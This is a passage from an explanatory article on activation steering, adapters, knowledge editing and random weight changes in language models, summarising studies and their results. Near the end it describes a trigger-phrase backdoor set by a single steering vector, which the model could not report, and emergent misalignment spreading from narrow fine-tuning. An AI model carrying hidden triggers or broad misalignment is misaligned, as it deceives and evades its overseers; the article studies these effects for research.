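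Steering and prompting can also work together. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, steering a 12-billion-parameter model at a strength of 0.5, with an instruction encouraging the target sentiment, changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without the instruction. Adding the instruction therefore allows weaker steering, which does less damage.

Steering has a clearer advantage over written instructions when the prompt discourages the target behaviour. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the target concept, the written instruction held up worst of all the methods. Tan and colleagues created the same kind of shift with discouraging sentences, but Bao and colleagues tested it on free-form answers.

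### Steering only four tokens of the prompt

Most methods add the vector at every token, including each one the model writes. Bao and colleagues instead steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. These tokens affect the answer because the model attends to stored information about them as it writes. In the earlier formula, the generated tokens have no λv, only the Δ terms that result from attending to the steered tokens. An ordinary vector can't simply be moved to these positions, so Bao and colleagues train new vectors and their strengths on 72 examples per concept.

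With the same training objective, the four-token vectors scored 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.05 on Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors added at every token scored 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92. The four-token vectors' advantage is modest on these short prompts but much larger on school maths problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| Measure and method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
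| Correct answers, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Correct answers, written instruction | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Correct answers, every token steered | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Correct answers, four tokens steered | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Combined score, written instruction | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Combined score, every token steered | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Combined score, four tokens steered | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

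Even the written instruction reduced accuracy, so some of the loss comes from having to mention an irrelevant concept while solving a problem. Steering every token reduced accuracy far more, and steering four tokens avoided much of that loss.

On the two smaller models, however, the four-token vectors often failed to produce the concept in an acceptable answer. When Bao and colleagues compared positions, prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up between a fifth and a third of the prompt. In a 1,000-token prompt they make up 0.4 per cent and may have little effect. The 32-billion-parameter model did much better, but a four-token vector fitted on short prompts still needs testing on long ones.

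The table also shows that a high combined score doesn't mean the answers are correct. On the smallest model, steering every token gave nearly twice the combined score of steering four tokens, but only about a fifth as many correct answers. The judge scored text on whether it mentioned the concept, stayed on topic and read well, not on whether the answer was correct. For tasks with a correct answer, experimenters have to check that separately.

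## Weight changes fitted on little data

In SteerScope's language test, an adapter kept over 90 per cent of its gain outside English, while an optimised vector kept only 57 per cent on the smaller model. This is a little surprising, because an adapter has far more freedom to fit details specific to its tuning prompts. Perhaps training uses little of that freedom and produces something close to a steering vector.

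### What a weight change adds

Changing a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW adds the vector ΔWx to its output, which depends on the input x. In an adapter of rank one, ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are fixed lists of numbers, and therefore

ΔWx = (a·x)b.

Such an adapter always adds a multiple of b, whose size and sign depend on a·x. Suppose b makes German more likely and the inputs for four questions have just two coordinates each. The table compares a "steady" adapter with a = (0.5, 0) and an "erratic" one with a = (0, 1).

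| Question | Input x | Steady adapter adds | Erratic adapter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg (tuning) | (10, 1) | 5b | b |
| Rice (tuning) | (10, 2) | 5b | 2b |
| Soup (held-out) | (11, −1) | 5.5b | −b |
| Leaves (shifted) | (9, −2) | 4.5b | −2b |

Both adapters push towards German on the two tuning questions. On the new questions, the steady adapter still acts much like the steering vector 5b, but the erratic one pushes away from German. A steering vector can also have opposite effects on different prompts, but only because later layers respond to it differently, whereas the change an adapter makes can already point away from German before it reaches those layers.

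The steady adapter is steady because it responds to something that all four inputs share. If μ is the average input, any weight change splits exactly into

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ),

where ΔWμ is the same on every prompt. The adapter behaves like a constant vector when this shared term is much larger than the rest. Across the four questions, the shared term accounts for 99.5 per cent of the average squared length of what the steady adapter adds, and for none of what the erratic one adds. On the two tuning questions alone, however, the erratic adapter's figure would be 90 per cent. The split is informative only if μ comes from prompts that played no part in the training.

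### Turning a weight change into a vector

In practice, adapters sit inside a layer, so their effect passes through further computation before it reaches the residual stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares how a small weight change and a small activation change affect an MLP's output. To a first approximation, the two effects have the same form, except for one term that comes from changing the MLP's output matrix. An activation change can reproduce that term only if it is made after the MLP. The paper recommends steering even later, after the layer has added its output to the residual stream, because this also covers the attention module.

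The activation changes may depend on the input, so the result does not guarantee that a fixed vector is enough. The correspondence between weight changes and activation changes also has limits. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give 4 and −2. If training should raise the 4 to 6 and leave the −2 unchanged, doubling the weight on F does this, but multiplying the layer's whole output by 1.5 gives 6 and −3, and adding 2 to it gives 6 and 0.

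Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do convert adapters into fixed vectors. They multiply an adapter by a strength s and follow how an activation changes as s rises from zero:

h(x, s) = h(x) + s·g(x) + r.

Here g(x) is the initial rate of change on prompt x, and r is an error whose upper limit is proportional to s². Halving the strength s halves the intended effect but cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. Because g(x) still differs between prompts, they average it over a sample, which gives the fixed vector with the smallest mean squared error on that sample.

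The conversion therefore works if the adapter's effect is roughly proportional to its strength and similar on every prompt. The conversion would turn the steady adapter into 5b. It would yield no vector for the erratic adapter, because that adapter's pushes average to zero. Kunda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the averaging error that depends on how far apart the sampled activations are. The error could be much larger on new prompts whose activations fall well outside that range.

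### How much of a trained adapter is constant

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured the split between shared and varying terms in rank-8 adapters for 18 language models. They trained the adapters on 17 tasks with correct answers and on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a made-up letter code.

The adapters changed the activations in much the same direction on every prompt. The average cosine between an individual change and the shared one was 0.91 on the tasks and 0.84 on the behaviours. Adapters with random weights scored 0.84 and 0.66 on the same measure, because the inputs to a layer have a lot in common and almost any matrix will turn them into similar vectors. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that training found a constant direction.

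A better test is to keep only one of the terms and measure the behaviour on new inputs. The table gives the share of the adapter's gain that remained.

| What the adapter learned | Constant term only | Constant term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with correct answers | 85% | 61% |
| Traits (such as a language or persona) | 88% | 33% |
| Rules the model can already follow, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
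| Arbitrary codes and lookup tables | 74% | 26% |

For traits, which are closest to the German example, the constant term produces most of the effect. The result for tasks is less clear, because either term alone could produce most of the gain, and two other ways of removing the constant term left 75 and 84 per cent of it. The result for rules is more surprising, because adding the same vectors each time was enough even though the last word is different in every prompt. Presumably the original model could already find that word.

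Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly, as one vector per layer, and compared it with rank-8 adapters on the same tasks. Average accuracy was 74.6 per cent with the vectors, 74.5 per cent with the adapters and 62.0 per cent with neither. The vectors matched the adapters with far fewer trainable parameters, about 43,000 against 9.2 million on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A vector at every layer is still a larger change than the single vector used in most steering experiments.

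Constant vectors did much worse when the model had little pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B could learn to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems with an adapter, but in only 7 or 8 with constant vectors. After 105 billion tokens, it could learn 38 to 41 with constant vectors. So a vector can get a model that already writes German to answer in German, but teaching a model a language it barely knows may require an adapter.

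These results also suggest that mean-difference vectors can score poorly even when a better vector exists. On the four traits, the trained vectors scored 0.45 for following the target behaviour, compared with 0.20 for the best of three methods, including averaging, that calculate vectors from activations. The strength for each method was set using 200 instructions, and the scores came from 800 others.

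The direction doesn't have to be exact either. Across the nine behaviours, the trained vectors kept at least 90 per cent of their gain when rotated by up to 34 degrees, and at least half when rotated by up to 50 degrees. Under the earlier noise model, with noise three times as long as the true difference, three pairs give a vector about 60 degrees off, and about 20 pairs are needed to get within 34 degrees. This comparison somewhat understates how well small samples do, because rotating a vector without lengthening it also weakens its push in the original direction, which a higher steering strength could offset. Errors that lean towards another behaviour are more serious. When Gröger and colleagues rotated one trait's vectors towards another's, the vectors lost more than a tenth of their gain beyond 13 degrees.

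An adapter's gain also depends on when it is active. On six tasks, adapters active only while the model read the prompt kept 83 per cent of their gain, compared with 12 per cent for adapters active only while it wrote the answer. This fits Bao and colleagues' success with steering only a few tokens of the prompt.

### Training that teaches more than its examples

Fine-tuning sometimes changes how a model responds to prompts very different from its training examples. For example, a model trained to choose risky options in invented scenarios may afterwards describe itself as risk-seeking, although no training example contained such a description. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) investigates its cause in Gemma 3 12B.

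One set of training examples taught the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options. Another gave distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and in the test the model had to name the city and answer questions about it. A third gave inputs and outputs of a function with a random name, and in the test the model had to describe the function.

Adapters at a single layer did as well as adapters at every layer on the risk task, and much better on the other two. On those two tasks, adapters at every layer learned the examples but almost completely failed the wider test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller change avoids overfitting. They seem to have picked the best layer by its test score, which inflates the single-layer results, but on the function task single-layer adapters did well across a broad range of layers.

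To see what the single-layer adapters added, Wang and colleagues recorded their output on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The adapters had rank 64, so their outputs could have varied in many directions, but nearly all lay close to a single line. A weakness of this test is that it ignores the sign of the cosine, so the erratic adapter in the example above would also pass.

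Replacing the adapters with single vectors gives stronger evidence. Vectors extracted from the adapters also produced the wider effects on the function task, though less reliably than the adapters did. Vectors trained from scratch on the same examples matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks, so adding one vector was enough for surprisingly wide carry-over. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the model already represents concepts such as risk or Tokyo and uses these representations in many ways, so a vector that activates one of them on the training examples also affects everything else that depends on it.

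An important qualification to the city and function results is that Wang and colleagues chose where to apply the constant vector, adding it only at the tokens of the code name. If they had added it to every token, the model might have talked about Tokyo regardless of the question. Training from different random starts also gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, as one would expect if many directions fit the same examples.

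In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options if a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model made the right choice on almost all new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to require a change that depends on the prompt.

The likely explanation involves attention. At the last token, the model forms a query and compares it with a key for each earlier token to decide where to take information from. The steering vector changes the query to match the trigger's key, so the model takes information that favours risk from the trigger, but only when the trigger is present. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. The λv term can therefore be the same on every prompt while the Δ terms make the behaviour conditional.

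However, this did not make the behaviour carry over more widely. When asked whether it had such a trigger, the model did worse than before training, with either the adapter or the vector.

### Adapters trained without a target behaviour

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* also uses its single-prompt search to train adapters. The tuning prompt defines a as 8 + 2 and b as 9 + 1 and asks for a × b. With one adapter, the model answered in Portuguese on this prompt and on three published examples with other numbers.

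The answers were fluent but wrong. On the tuning prompt, the model confused multiplication with addition and got 17 instead of 100. On the other prompts, it gave −24, 12 and 10 instead of 24, 60 and 110. Mack and Turner had the impression that adapters carry over less coherently than vectors. But the arithmetic had already failed on the tuning prompt, so these examples show the use of Portuguese carrying over along with the arithmetic errors. The arithmetic vector that raised accuracy to 63 per cent is not a fair comparison, because it came from a different version of the prompt that included a worked example.

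All four answers also begin with "alguém pode" ("can someone"), so the adapter may have promoted only this opening, like the vector for "Kochen" in the German example. Testing the adapter on a few questions unrelated to arithmetic would help settle this.

A later search, using 384 prompts, trained 20 sets of adapters on a 14-billion-parameter chat model to give answers unlike the original model's. It then replaced each set with a vector, the average difference that set had made to the model's activations. A language model described how each adapter set and each vector changed the answers. The two descriptions matched well for five of the 20 sets. Three of those five had a clear theme, which was follow-up questions, preachiness or empathy.

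The five are not sharply separated from the rest, as the matching scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86. One set of adapters made the model rude on almost every prompt, and its vector could not reproduce the rudeness but still scored 0.80. A behaviour that an adapter produces across prompts may therefore not be reproducible with a vector, at least not one found by averaging. The averages also included activations from the test prompts, so those prompts were tuning prompts for the vectors.

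### Edits that repeat the trained answer

Knowledge editing is the extreme case of training on little data, because it aims to change a single fact. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of teaching a model that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. The edited model answers "Who founded Microsoft?" with "Steve Jobs", but when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it may also answer "Steve Jobs".

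ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that calculate a low-rank weight change for a chosen part of a model. Researchers edited many facts in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and measured the average probability it gave the newly trained answer on questions where that answer is wrong.

| Question, in terms of the example | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which college did Microsoft's founder attend? | 0.3% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
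| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 37.5% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| Who founded Amazon? | 0.3% | 56.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Who founded Amazon? (after a reminder that Jobs founded Microsoft) | 4.6% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 18.3% |

ROME and MEMIT tie the new answer to the subject, so it appears on almost any question about Microsoft but rarely on a question about Amazon. This may be because the vector a in the rank-one formula responds to the activation for "Microsoft", so a·x is large whenever Microsoft comes up, and b pushes the output towards "Steve Jobs" whatever the question. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, spreads the answer to other companies as well.

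A test with paraphrases would miss these errors, because a paraphrase such as "Who established Microsoft?" has the same correct answer as the tuning prompt. Two other editing methods in the study produced fewer of these errors, but mainly because their edits often failed even on paraphrases.

The new knowledge partly carried over. On the questions that required a further step, such as the one about the college, ROME raised the probability of the correct answer from 5 to 18 per cent, but it raised the probability of the trained answer much more. The correct answer was more probable than the trained one in 94 per cent of cases before editing and in 35 per cent afterwards. Zhang, Ye and colleagues then added constraints that make the edited model process the new fact more like a fact stated in its prompt. This cut the probability of the trained answer from 41 to 11 per cent and barely changed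 that of the correct answer.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) links overfitting to training for too long. After editing with two newer methods, the model gave edited facts an average probability of 98 to 99 per cent, well above what an unedited model gives the facts it recalls. This happened even though training put random text before the prompt to make the edit depend less on context. The errors on related questions are better evidence of overfitting, because a high probability on the edited fact is not harmful in itself. But such high probabilities do suggest stopping the optimisation earlier when there is only one example.

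### A procedure learned from 448 examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues trained adapters for a 0.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of spatial problem. In one, the model must say whether a landmark on a map is ahead of, behind, left of or right of an observer. In the other, StepGame, it must work out how two people are positioned from a chain of statements about where people stand. After training on 448 worked solutions, the model solved 96 per cent of the observer problems and 91 per cent of the StepGame problems. A rank-one adapter trained on the full 7,168 examples did even better.

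Certain kinds of problem were left out of the training data to test what the adapters had learned. Training started from a copy of the model with a published weight edit that stops it from repeating itself endlessly.

| Left out of training | Correct before training | Correct after training without it | Correct after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the sentence patterns | 31% | 82% | 95% |
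| The five hardest levels | 22% | 42% | 93% |
| Some combinations of heading and answer | 24% | 33–50% | 100% |

The skill carried over well to new wording, partly to harder problems, and poorly to new combinations of familiar elements, where the gains were not statistically significant. In one failure, the model correctly wrote that right is south for an observer facing east, but then concluded that a landmark to the south was behind the observer, as it would be for someone facing north. The model had learned an association between "south" and "behind" that overrode its own reasoning.

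This training also harmed the model's performance on other tasks. Beforehand, the model correctly answered 94 per cent of questions about which of two points on a map is closer to a third, and 92 per cent of the same questions phrased in terms of product prices and weights. Afterwards it correctly answered at most 2 per cent of either. It treated the distance questions as StepGame problems, and often gave a direction when the question asked for a letter. Even the rank-one adapter had this effect, so a low rank does not prevent a change from affecting other tasks.

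Training on one target task had similarly interfered with the other. An adapter trained only on observer problems used their solution format on every StepGame problem and got 12 of 200 right. Training on both kinds together fixed this. Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest that adding some distance questions to the training data might also preserve the model's ability to answer them, but they have not tested this. Similarly, someone who wants German answers only to cooking questions would do well to include other questions with English answers in the training data.

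### Narrow training that spreads

A change in the model's character can spread further than a solution format. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Later studies induced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Training a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. The training data is called narrow because its examples cover one subject, and it may still contain many examples.

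*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. A steering vector for honesty, computed from the original model, still made the fine-tuned model more honest. This suggests that a vector may remain usable after a model's weights are updated.

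If training adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt, that would explain both this spread and the useful carry-over in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A vector learned from bad financial advice, for example, would also be added when someone asks about medicine. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* The changes in activations on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, and more than a comparison with random vectors would predict.

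Some questions, however, bring out much worse answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This fits the same account, because the original model's state on a prompt affects how it responds to a given weight change.

Full fine-tuning can spread a behaviour less than a small adapter does, even though it can change every weight. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Full fine-tuning moved the model's activations slightly away from a direction associated with misalignment (cosine −0.10), while even a rank-one adapter moved them towards it (cosine 0.17). On a second set of prompts, full fine-tuning also moved the activations towards misalignment,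 but less than the adapters did.

A possible reason is that a small adapter must rely on the model's existing broad directions, while full fine-tuning can find a solution specific to code. If so, restricting the weight change reduces overfitting but makes unwanted spread more likely. The evidence is thin, since full fine-tuning does cause emergent misalignment in other models. Among the adapters for this model, a higher rank and a higher learning rate made the misalignment worse, so restricting the rank did not by itself increase the spread.

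### Random weight changes

Some weight changes are useful without any training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models. On a set of school maths problems, 64 per cent of the changed versions of the largest model (32 billion parameters) were at least as accurate as the original, compared with none for the smallest (0.5 billion). Versions that improved at one task often got worse at another.

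An unchanged model is too weak a baseline for a tuned weight change. If a large model gets a little better at maths after an edit, a random edit of the same size might have done the same. Shuffling the entries of an edit, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did, is a simple way to check.

Gan and Isola also turned the finding into a training method. They tried 5,000 random changes to the weights, scored each on 200 training examples, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. On the maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent. Voting among repeated answers from the unchanged model gave 82.5 per cent, so a good part of the gain came from the changed weights. A breakdown of the gains under strict marking attributed 19 percentage points to fixing the format of answers and 12 points to solving problems that the original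 model had got wrong.

The method would not work with a handful of examples. If all 5,000 versions had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, about half would get three out of three questions right and tie for first place. Gan and Isola measured the test accuracy above on separate questions, so luck in the selection does not inflate it.

In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested whether a search restricted to a few directions finds weight changes as good as those from an unrestricted search when all changes are selected before the test. On a number puzzle, the restricted search did better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. Choosing changes by their test scores gave better results, but this can't be done in practice.

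Random weight changes are much less promising for behaviours than for maths. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random changes per model on their nine behaviours, kept the 20 that scored best and tested them again on held-out prompts. In ten of the 18 models, none of these changes improved any behaviour. In the other eight, successes were more common for behaviours whose trained vectors tolerated larger changes in length and direction. The three behaviours with the least tolerant vectors had no successes in any model.
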